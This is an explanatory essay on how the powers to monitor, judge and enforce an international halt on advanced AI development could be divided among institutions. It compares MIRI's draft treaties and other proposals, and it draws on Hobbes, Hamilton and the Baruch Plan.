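# One authority or several: who should hold the power to enforce a halt on advanced AI development

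## What powers does a halt require, and who could receive them?

A halt on advanced AI development is an enforced stop on AI training and research above agreed limits. It lasts until someone with the authority lifts those limits. Supporters fear that developers will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, before anyone knows how to control it. Proposals differ over where the limits should sit and which countries must accept them, but every version needs people to look for violations, people to decide whether one has happened, and people with the means to stop it.

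Suppose someone has already imposed a halt. This first enforcer might be a government, a group of governments or a company, and it might have used its own powerful AI system to find and shut down rival projects. The halt now has to last for years, perhaps decades, and the first enforcer must choose a recipient, a body to take over its authority. It can give all its powers to one body or split them among several.

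An enforcer could also keep its powers, which is the source of most of the worry about this kind of halt. If it can enter any data centre and switch it off, it has power over every economy that runs on computing. If it also keeps the AI system that helped it impose the halt, it will be the only one that hasn't stopped. It alone would judge when the danger had passed, and it would lose its position by judging that it had. Good intentions at the outset are weak protection, because the power would outlast the leaders who had them. Rival states that saw no way to remove the enforcer later would have a reason to resist it early, by building in secret or by attacking. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking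 about the companies that build AI, but the remark applies even more to anyone able to shut all of them down.

### Four functions and one suspected data centre

In a hypothetical case, a large building is registered as a cold store but draws 30 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. A former employee says that racks of servers fill the upper floors. The response depends on four functions.

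Before inspectors can check a site, someone must decide how many chips it may run without a licence, how much computation a training run may use and which research is off limits. Setting these rules requires technical knowledge and a procedure for changing the limits, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less hardware. The rule-setter also decides when the halt ends.

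Monitoring means gathering and assessing evidence about whether developers are keeping to the limits. For the cold store, that evidence might include electricity records, chip sales, thermal images from satellites and the former employee's testimony. At some point an inspector has to enter the building, so monitoring also requires a right of entry and a way to respond if the owner or the government refuses it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres made the case for monitoring in September 2026, when he said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

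Adjudication means deciding, on that evidence, whether a violation has occurred. Heat and heavy power use could come from a forbidden training run, but also from a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud provider dodging local taxes. The adjudicator needs judges or people in a similar role, technical advisers, and a way to hear the owner's side. It also needs a standard of proof. Civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely true than false, while criminal courts require something close to certainty. The rules for a halt could use either standard or a different one.

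Measures to make a violator stop range from fines and a ban on further chip sales, through economic sanctions, cutting the power and seizing the hardware, to military force. International organisations seldom have any of these means themselves and depend on states to provide them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt, assumed this dependence in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Article I obliges each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" that other parties take against superintelligence projects outside the agreement.

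### Who could hold them, and in what arrangement

An international agency is the obvious recipient of these powers, but there are others. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Such a department could call on a state's police and courts, which no international agency can do, but it would have no authority abroad. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly might be well placed to set or lift the limits, but another body would have to inspect suspected sites and cut their power.

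These examples suggest that who receives the powers and how they are arranged are partly separate choices. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models by function, including enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and building scientific consensus. The review leaves open how many of these functions one institution should take on. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that both promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects for its diversion to weapons, as an example of a combined mandate. It also leaves open whether a new institution should be tightly centralised or should steer a group of other organisations.

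For a halt, there are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the functions | What happens at the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Single authority | One body monitors, adjudicates and enforces | The same agency inspects the building, rules on the evidence and shuts the site down |
| Internal separation | One body, with separate organs or staff for each function | The agency's inspectors pass their file to its own tribunal, and a third office acts on the ruling |
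| Functional division | A separate institution for each function | An inspectorate takes the case to an independent court, and a group of states carries out the court's order |
| Parallel authority | Several bodies, each with the same function and free to act alone | Two agencies investigate independently, and either can order a shutdown |

Any of these can include rule-setting or leave it to another body. For instance, a conference of states might keep the power to set the limits and give the other three functions to a single authority.

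People who call for "divided" power over a halt may mean either of the last two rows. Functional division gives each institution a different function. The servers keep running unless the inspectorate reports, the court convicts and the enforcing states act. Parallel authority gives several institutions the same function. If one agency misses the cold store, or takes a bribe to ignore it, the other can still close it. But a second agency also increases the risk to an innocent owner, because either one can close the building by mistake. Simple probability models can quantify this tradeoff.

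These arrangements can also be mixed. Two rival inspectorates could submit evidence to one court, so that each checked the other's findings while the court alone controlled enforcement. Someone who argues for "dividing power" has not chosen a design until they specify which function to divide and in what sense.

### Missed violations and wrongful enforcement

Anyone who receives these powers can miss a violation, letting a forbidden project continue, or enforce wrongfully, acting against someone who broke no rule. An inspector causes a missed violation by overlooking the servers, a judge by demanding too much proof, and an enforcing state by preferring not to act. Delay has the same effect if the ruling takes longer than the breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach a dangerous result after it starts breaking the rules.

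Ordinary regulators can tolerate some missed violations because they usually get another chance to act. A factory that pollutes a river this year can be fined next year. Supporters of a halt believe that one successful project could produce a system nobody can switch off, and that it may then be too late to correct the mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty reflects this worry. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, parties must refuse to permit work that materially advances towards it, as well as superintelligence itself.

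A nuclear-armed state may interpret a raid or a cyberattack on its territory as the start of a war, so wrongful enforcement there may not be the lesser harm that it looks like when the target is a cold store in a small country. Even notifying another government carries risk. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) relayed Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments still lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, or a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack, and a forced shutdown would carry more of that risk than a warning.

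A little arithmetic shows how the two errors bear on the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that the site is in violation, *M* the harm from missing a real violation and *W* the harm from acting against an innocent site. Standing by has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting, if it works, has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting is the better choice when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If *M* is 100, a probability of about 1% is enough to justify a short power cut that would do 1 unit of harm to an innocent owner (*W* = 1). For an air strike that could start a war, with *W* also at 100, the threshold rises to 50%. On this reasoning, the standard of proof for enforcing a halt should rise with the severity of the measure, and reversible measures should come first.

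The evidence will often be weaker than it looks. Suppose that inspectors screen 10,000 large buildings, 50 of which hide forbidden projects, and that their remote methods flag 90% of the violators and 5% of the innocent sites. They will flag 45 violators and about 500 innocent sites, so a flagged building has only about an 8% chance of being a violator. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the building, that chance would rise to about 62%, as long as the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests relied on the same electricity records, the second would add very little.

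One weakness of the formula is that treating a missed violation as infinitely bad lowers the threshold to zero, so the faintest suspicion justifies any measure. But *W* can also be enormous, because war between nuclear powers is close to the worst thing that can happen. Much of the disagreement over how quickly a recipient should be able to act comes down to the ratio between these two harms, which nobody has a good way to measure.

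### Capture, deadlock and accountability

Three tests help to compare the arrangements. One is capture, which is control of a body's decisions by an interest that the body was meant to restrain or be independent of. Capture takes two forms, corresponding to the two errors, and a design that guards well against one can be very vulnerable to the other. In capture to permit, the owner of the cold store might bribe or threaten the inspectors into looking away. In capture to abuse, a rival company or a hostile government might steer the inspectors towards a lawful data centre that it wanted closed.

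Deadlock occurs when no decision can be made because a body whose agreement is needed withholds it. Political scientists call a person or body that can block a decision in this way a veto player. Some blocking is useful, as when a court refuses to approve a raid because the evidence is thin. During a halt, though, inaction lets AI development continue, because the servers keep running while the court and the inspectorate argue.

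A recipient is accountable if it must later explain its decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. If the building had really been a cold store and its food had spoiled, the owner would want to know who had made the mistake, who would pay and who could lose their post over it. The public would want the same answers if the recipient let a violation through, but that failure is harder to pursue because it may go unnoticed until it is too late. Separate institutions can check one another's decisions, but may also blame one another for failures.

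### Where things stand in late 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had imposed a halt, and no international body had a mandate to impose one. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against threats to peace, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto either.

Interest in slowing down has grown quickly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow their work until safety research and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but did not help fill in the details. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, however, want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*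 (2026), and the agreement that President Trump reached with a group of technology executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

Governments have made declarations about controlling AI but have done less to build institutions for it. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that at the UN that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. The institute relies on national governments to enforce the rules and names no common body to receive that power. In November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent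 oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He was asking for rule-setting and some monitoring, which falls well short of the power to close a data centre.

The United States and China, whose consent matters most, have a forum for discussing AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported its creation in September; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Both governments said the forum's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). EconoTimes found that in mid-November, public statements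 still did not specify who would staff the accompanying incident channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would restrict how the two countries use AI in war but leave them free to build more powerful systems. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

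The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance tries to build agreement among countries. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. Neither body can compel anyone to stop developing AI. Tony Oweke, who once advised Kenya's UN mission on digital matters and helped to secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review them and perhaps give them more power will come in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, who served on the Scientific Panel, told him that only "a handful of AI companies" and their host governments could slow or stop AI development. The first enforcer would therefore almost certainly come from this group, and it would have to create a new body or greatly strengthen an existing one before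 it could hand over its power.

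## How do existing proposals share out these powers?

Two of the most detailed plans for handing over these powers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) run by all the countries that join. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries could join later. Much of the second draft repeats the wording of the first, down to the numbering of the articles, so most of the important differences come from the change in who decides.

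MIRI offers the agency draft as an illustration and says its staff are "not well-versed in international law". It expects a real arrangement to spread the provisions over several treaties. Governments did this with nuclear weapons, where separate agreements set up the IAEA, banned the spread of weapons and limited the US and Soviet arsenals. A government that liked the rules could still assign inspections to one body and judging to another.

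### What would count as a violation?

Both drafts set limits based on the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, used to train a model. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model if it uses more than 10²³. Developers may carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision, and smaller ones freely. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must declare the hardware and keep it in a monitored facility.

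If the 20,000 chips in the cold store were H100s, the building would hold 1,250 times that amount. A hidden cluster of that size is a violation whatever it is used for, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model there. A cloud provider hiding the cluster to avoid local taxes would also be in violation, but a cryptocurrency mine might not be if its chips were useless for AI.

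Evidence of training would make things worse for the owner. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. Article II of MIRI's agency draft treats anyone who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, and provides no way to rebut this. The owner would therefore gain little by showing that the model was only meant to design medicines.

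Fixed limits leave an adjudicator less to decide, but they also apply to people who pose no danger. Sixteen H100s are about what a well-funded university lab owns, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition draft, published in May 2026. Someone still has to decide whether a violation warrants a warning letter or a raid.

### The agency draft: fifteen votes and no veto

The ISIA would have three organs. Every member state would have one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year to set overall policy and adopt the budget. The Executive Council would have 15 seats. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five, and the Conference would fill the other ten for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. The Technical Secretariat would employ the technical staff and be led by a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for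 four years and could dismiss.

Each Council member has one vote, so the permanent members do not have the veto they hold in the Security Council. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would also have removed that veto for atomic violations. Most Council decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two thirds. The Council needs ten members present to meet, so the ten elected members could meet without the five permanent ones, but only if all ten attended.

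Suppose the cold store is in a member country and the former employee contacts the ISIA. Under MIRI's draft, members must not retaliate against informants and must offer them asylum. A division of the Secretariat compares the testimony with satellite images and electricity data. Much of this evidence has to come from governments, which under the draft must use their own surveillance to check on one another.

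The case can come before the Council through the Secretariat's analysis or a member government's request. The Council may ask for more information, drop the matter or approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Approval takes a majority, which is eight votes if all 15 seats are filled. The host country must then let the inspectors in within 24 hours. While the inspectors wait, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves it.

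Two provisions protect the host. The host and the government that requested the inspection must both approve the members of the inspection team, although lists of acceptable inspectors drawn up beforehand should prevent most disputes. The host also does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council votes to change the cap.

A government that suspects the cold store can instead start with a complaint under Article XI. The host has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the government that complained can ask the Council to adjudicate and request an inspection as part of that process. Neither Article X, on inspections, nor Article XI sets a deadline for the Council's own votes. The published deadlines therefore give only the minimum length of a case, and whether the process is fast enough depends on the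 breakout time.

Once inspectors find the servers, the same Council that sent them decides whether the host has violated the treaty, based on a case prepared by a Secretariat that the Council oversees. If the host sits on the Council, the voting rules don't bar it from taking part, though it has only one vote in 15.

After finding a violation, the Council can demand more monitoring, order the host to give up the hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action by member states. At sites that owners have declared, the ISIA can directly order a pause in a training run and require owners to power off chips whose use it cannot verify. But it has no police or soldiers. At the cold store it depends on the host government, which Article I obliges to close the site. If that government refuses, the ISIA depends on other governments.

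### Force before judgement

Article XII of MIRI's agency draft lets any member state take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes, against anyone who is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to. The state needs "credible evidence", and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

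Other members agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target if it later tries to build superintelligence.

The Council reviews every Protective Action, but only after it has begun. If the Council finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same measures against the attacker that it could have used against the cold store's host. The ISIA can also end an operation by certifying that the dangerous activity has stopped.

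Enforcement here comes before adjudication, which reverses the usual order. A state that bombs the cold store decides for itself whether its evidence is credible and whether the situation is an emergency. The Council may have recommended the strike, but the state does not need its approval. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the ruling comes too late to protect the owner.

The standard of proof is also surprisingly similar for inspections and military strikes. A challenge inspection requires "credible information" and a strike requires "credible evidence". States may demand more certainty before using force because it must be necessary and proportionate. But these requirements don't specify whether a 20% chance of a violation is enough, and two governments could interpret them very differently.

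One serious argument for leaving this decision to states is that a government that believed a rival was days from building superintelligence would probably act whatever the treaty said, and an international agency could not stop it. Writing the power into the draft at least attaches some conditions to it and lets potential violators know what to expect. But it also gives a legal justification to a government with other motives for an attack. The draft bans using Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime, but it would again be up to the Council to object afterwards.

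The ISIA therefore looks like a single authority, except for the use of force. It combines monitoring and adjudication, with a fairly weak internal separation between the Secretariat and the Council. The Council approves the inspections, and the Director-General can create or abolish the Secretariat's divisions. Enforcement by force is a parallel authority because each state with the means to act may do so alone.

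### The coalition draft: two governments and two vetoes

In the coalition draft, the Executive Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China, as MIRI puts it. They decide by unanimous consensus. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) replaces the Secretariat, and either government can veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and accept its limits without ever getting a seat on the Council.

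The published deadlines are the same, but the Council must now approve an inspection by consensus, so the outcome depends on where the cold store is. If it is in a third country, the United States and China must both agree to inspect it. If it is in one of those two, the suspected government must agree to the inspection and then to any finding that it broke the agreement. Under the agency draft, 14 other governments could outvote it.

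The two powers can still investigate without each other's permission. Each runs its own verification effort, using its intelligence services, and the CTB must give both of them everything it receives or produces. Under the agency draft, by contrast, the ISIA shares its information about declared training runs with member states only if it decides that a run has broken the rules. A corrupt ISIA official could hide a suspicious run by never reaching that decision, while a corrupt CTB official would also have to falsify the records sent to two wary governments.

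The institute chose this design because it believes an international body should take on only the functions that must be centralised. It thinks the United States and China would insist on checking each other's compliance themselves. Both already have large intelligence services and a strong motive to use them, and no international body has ever had an intelligence service of comparable strength. The CTB would do only the work that needs a common office, such as keeping the chip registers, setting technical standards and coordinating inspections.

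The two vetoes have opposite effects at different points in the agreement. According to MIRI, a company that wants to carry out a medium-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so either country can prevent the run. This summary is stricter than the commentary in one version of the coalition draft, which describes these runs as needing a report but no approval. The agency draft is more permissive. It lets the company begin if the ISIA hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

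The servers at the cold store are already running, and they keep running unless both governments agree to act. A veto therefore favours the violator when others need permission to stop AI work, although it favours caution when the work needs permission to start. A designer could require a unanimous vote to allow an activity but only a single vote to investigate it. The coalition draft requires unanimity to allow an activity, but it does not let a single vote start an investigation.

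If China refused an inspection of a site on its territory, the United States would have only diplomacy, sanctions and Article XII, which the coalition draft keeps. Either country could use force based on its own evidence. The Council would still review the action, but the government that took it could block a finding against itself. The Council can therefore settle a dispute between these two countries only when both want it settled. A smaller member has no such protection, because the United States and China could agree to condemn it.

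The institute chose short deadlines, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But a dispute between the two Council members might never get a ruling.

The case for the coalition draft is mostly practical. The United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin, and no halt could work if either stayed out. Each would be more likely to join if it could not be outvoted on matters it considers vital to its security. Other countries, however, would have to accept limits that two governments wrote and can change without them. Under the agency draft, they would at least elect ten members of the Council.

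MIRI suggests that the two governments work up to the full agreement in stages. Each country first tracks the AI chips and research on its own territory. They then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that they test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits, and other countries join. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 would fit the second stage. On this path, national governments do the monitoring for years before there is a common body to judge any of them.

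### Who could change the limits?

Suppose researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A run of 10²³ operations, which both drafts allow under supervision, would then be as dangerous as a run of 10²⁴ was before.

Both drafts let the Director-General change a limit immediately, without a vote, if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In MIRI's agency draft, if the Council can't reach a consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. If only ten members voted, six could keep a stricter limit in force.

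In the coalition draft, both governments have to approve the extension. If an American laboratory had made the discovery, the United States might want to keep the advantage, and it could restore the old limit on day 31 by refusing to approve the extension. The head of the CTB has the same power to react quickly as the head of the ISIA, but much less assurance that the reaction will last.

The rules for relaxing the limits also differ. Under the agency draft, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt a particular activity, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology, but only a simple majority to raise the general threshold for everyone if the Secretariat proposes it. A group of governments that wanted to resume AI development might therefore find it easier to weaken the whole halt than to win an exemption for one activity. Only a change to the treaty's purposes or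 voting rules requires an amendment, which any member state can block.

Under MIRI's coalition draft, the Executive Council decides on amendments, again by consensus, so the United States or China could stop the other from ending the halt early. This is an advantage over the agency draft, under which eight governments and a cooperative Director-General could raise the limits until they restricted very little.

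### A separate adjudicator

Both of the institute's drafts leave the judging to a council of governments. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, gave it to a body of its own. Their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes five institutions:

- a council of states for political decisions
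- a scientific commission to assess risks
- an agency to set standards and monitor compliance
- an adjudicator to settle disputes
- a laboratory to carry out AI work that is too risky for anyone else

The proposal would regulate AI systems in four tiers, according to the risk they pose to the world. Systems in the lowest tier need no common rules, and those in the second require a licence. Only the joint laboratory may develop systems in the third tier, and nobody may develop those in the fourth until better safety methods exist. The council could therefore bring about a halt by placing every system more advanced than today's in the fourth tier.

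At the cold store, the agency would gather the evidence, and the adjudicator would decide whether the host country had broken the rules. It would send its findings and a recommended penalty to the council. The council would choose the enforcement action, and member states would presumably carry it out. This proposal comes closest to functional division. Unlike either of the institute's drafts, it gives the host country a hearing before a body that did not order the inspection.

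It is hard to tell how much the hearing would matter, because the adjudicator only makes recommendations, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues did not specify whether the council could ignore a recommendation, how the council would vote or how long any step could take. They acknowledged that the procedures for monitoring and enforcement needed more work. The agency's powers are also somewhat unclear. Its general description includes enforcement, but the detailed list of its functions only lets it write guidelines and recommend measures to member states.

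The laboratory creates a different problem because it would be the only place in the world allowed to train the most advanced systems, giving whoever controlled it an advantage over everyone the rules had stopped. The council would authorise the laboratory's projects on the agency's advice and also set the risk thresholds for everybody else. Keeping the laboratory separate from the agency stops the inspectors from running the most powerful AI, but it does less to restrain the council, which would have a stake in both.

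### Who holds the off switch?

An order to stop AI development at a site has no effect until somebody turns off the servers, and two further proposals focus on this last step. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It then proposes international institutions to stop rivalry between states or secret development from causing those controls to collapse.

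In an emergency, the company that built a dangerous model, or the one that supplies its computing power, could be called on to shut it down. A reader of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong worried that this would be too slow, because the company would lose money by obeying. The reader suggested giving the regulator a shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The reader also wondered whether the plan intended something similar once chips had suitable controls built in.

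This suggestion makes a different institution responsible for handling each of the two errors. The regulator acts quickly, which reduces the risk of a missed violation, and a court compensates the victim of a wrongful shutdown. This arrangement suits a known data centre with a law-abiding owner. At the cold store, the owner has hidden the servers and would ignore a request to turn them off, so a switch would help only if it were built into the chips and the regulator could operate it remotely.

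A "multi-sovereign" design from 2026 relies on remote switches of this kind, held by both states and a central organisation. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few monitored facilities and develop AI there. It could punish a country by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Each harsher step would require more votes.

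Member states would have their own switches, which a minority of them could use together. The suggested threshold is around 30%, so 15 of 50 members, for example, could shut down a facility without the organisation's consent. A large enough minority could also make the organisation pause its own AI development. As a last resort, a single state could destroy a facility with missiles, and the facilities would be located far from cities to make this less deadly.

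The purpose is to stop anyone who gains control of the central organisation from using it to protect a dangerous project. A low threshold helps with that, because a violator would need the support of more than 70% of the members to be safe. But it also makes wrongful shutdowns easier, since 15 governments might close a lawful facility to hurt a rival. The threshold could be higher, even above half, but then a violator would need fewer supporters. The missiles are a less equal safeguard than the switches, because most countries cannot strike a distant facility.

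This design would be weakest against a hidden facility like the cold store. If the chips there contained working switches, states could turn them off remotely, but smuggled or older chips might have none. An organisation that controlled every official facility would still not control a hidden one. It could cut off the host country's access to AI, but stopping the servers might still require an inspection or an attack.

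The following table shows who would handle the cold store under the four designs that specify an international body's role in most detail.

| Proposal | Who monitors | Who judges | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agency draft | The ISIA's Secretariat, with evidence from governments | The 15-member Executive Council, usually by majority; a state using force judges first and the Council reviews | The host government, then other states through sanctions or force |
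| MIRI's coalition draft | The United States and China, each with its own effort, supported by the CTB | The United States and China by consensus; a state using force judges first | The host government, then other states through sanctions or force |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | An international agency | A separate adjudicator, which reports to the council | Member states, after the council chooses the measure |
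| Multi-sovereign design | The central organisation and member states | The central organisation's members by vote; states also judge for themselves | The central organisation by cutting access, a minority of states by remote switch, or one state by force |

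## Why unite these powers, and why separate them?

All four designs in the table leave the use of force to governments, largely because governments are unlikely to give it up. Whether they should give it up, and to whom, is part of a debate political thinkers have had for almost four centuries about whether one body should make the rules, judge who has broken them and punish offenders. Those thinkers mostly had kings, parliaments and courts in mind, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a halt on AI.

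### Hobbes and the court without an army

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes lived through the civil wars between Charles I and Parliament, and blamed them on a widespread belief that king, Lords and Commons could share power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people can live in peace only under a sovereign, a person or assembly with final authority over everyone. Chapter 18 lists the sovereign's rights, which include making law, judging disputes, commanding the army and raising money. Hobbes thought that none of these rights worked without the others. A sovereign who gives away the army cannot enforce the courts' rulings, and one who gives away taxation cannot pay the army.

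At the cold store, a tribunal's ruling would achieve nothing if the electricity belonged to a government that wanted the project to succeed.

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". His example was a government in which an assembly controls taxation, one man commands, and new laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He thought such a government was really three factions, and that it would sometimes fail to agree on good laws but more often run short of money.

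A ruler who accepts less power than the job requires will have to take more in an emergency. Hobbes warned that taking it then would look unjust and give people a reason to rebel, and that foreign rulers would gladly help them, as the French helped the barons who fought King John. A halt agency that began with only a right to inspect, then claimed a right to seize hardware after finding a secret project, could meet the same reaction. The host government would object that it had never agreed to seizures, and rival states might support it.

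Hobbes also thought that nobody could supervise a sovereign. A judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need another judge above him, and so on without end. By this reasoning, if a court could dismiss the head of a halt agency, the court would be the real authority, and people would have to worry about the court instead.

This regress is less damaging than it looks, because institutions can supervise one another in a circle. A court can block an agency's orders while depending on a council for its judges and on governments for its budget, so no one has final authority over everything. The United States has run on a similar principle since 1789 and survived a civil war, although Hobbes would have expected such a state to collapse.

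Hobbes's point about enforcement is harder to answer, but accepting it would require more than most supporters of a halt want. To satisfy Hobbes, the authority would need armed forces that could defeat those of any member, including the nuclear powers. An agency that combined only inspection and judgment would still depend on the governments it was supposed to restrain. Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign. He thought that states faced one another like gladiators, but that their subjects could still live and work in reasonable safety. Someone who believes that one secret AI project could endanger everybody cannot assume the same safety.

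### Hamilton on speed and blame

Alexander Hamilton made a milder case for unity while trying to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution, which created a single president. In *The Federalist 70* (1788), he argued that one person acts faster and keeps secrets better than a group, and that a group gets worse at both as it grows. He also argued that people with equal authority become rivals. They often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and if they argued against it and lost, they feel bound to defeat it.

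Speed and secrecy would matter during a halt. If 15 governments have to discuss an inspection of the cold store, one of them may warn the owner, who can move the servers before inspectors arrive.

Hamilton worried just as much that shared power would hide who was to blame. New York's governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council, and some of the appointments were scandalous. The governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nominations, and the public could not tell who was responsible. Hamilton thought people would watch a single officeholder more closely. He considered a small council more dangerous than one person, because an ambitious leader could unite its members and add their influence to his own. He thought even a dozen members were too few to prevent this.

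The council in MIRI's agency draft is only slightly larger, and the two governments in the coalition draft could find it even easier to agree to keep a technology they denied to everyone else.

Hamilton wanted this unity only in the executive. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", since argument encourages reflection and restrains the majority. By his reasoning, one official would be in charge of shutting down the cold store, and a larger body would set the limits. His reasoning doesn't support letting the same official judge the case. One of his two conditions for a safe executive was also that it depend on the people, and the head of an international agency doesn't answer to voters.

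One of Hamilton's examples even favours dividing the work. Rome had two consuls of equal rank, and he found it astonishing that they had not quarrelled more. He gave part of the credit to their custom of drawing lots to decide which consul governed the city and which took command in the provinces. The example is a warning about parallel authority, because two officials with the same job are likely to clash, and dividing the work gives them less to fight over.

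### The Baruch Plan and the problem of consent

In 1946 the United States proposed something close to a single authority for the whole world. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the supply of uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought that only the best-informed agency could recognise misuse.

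Ownership would also have made inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else caught running one would be a violator, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. MIRI's limits on chips work in a similar way, but its drafts leave most declared data centres with their owners.

Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that the Security Council, not the Authority, would have decided how to respond to grave violations, and that the Council's permanent members would have given up their vetoes on this subject. Even the best-known plan for a single authority therefore separated the inspectors from the body that could order sanctions or war.

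Baruch's argument against the veto was that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "To delay may be to die," he told the commission. The US consultants who had drafted an earlier version of the plan also expected a violator to need about a year, but they thought this gave other countries enough warning to go to war and bomb the plant. They left punishment out of their report. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they did so to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union.

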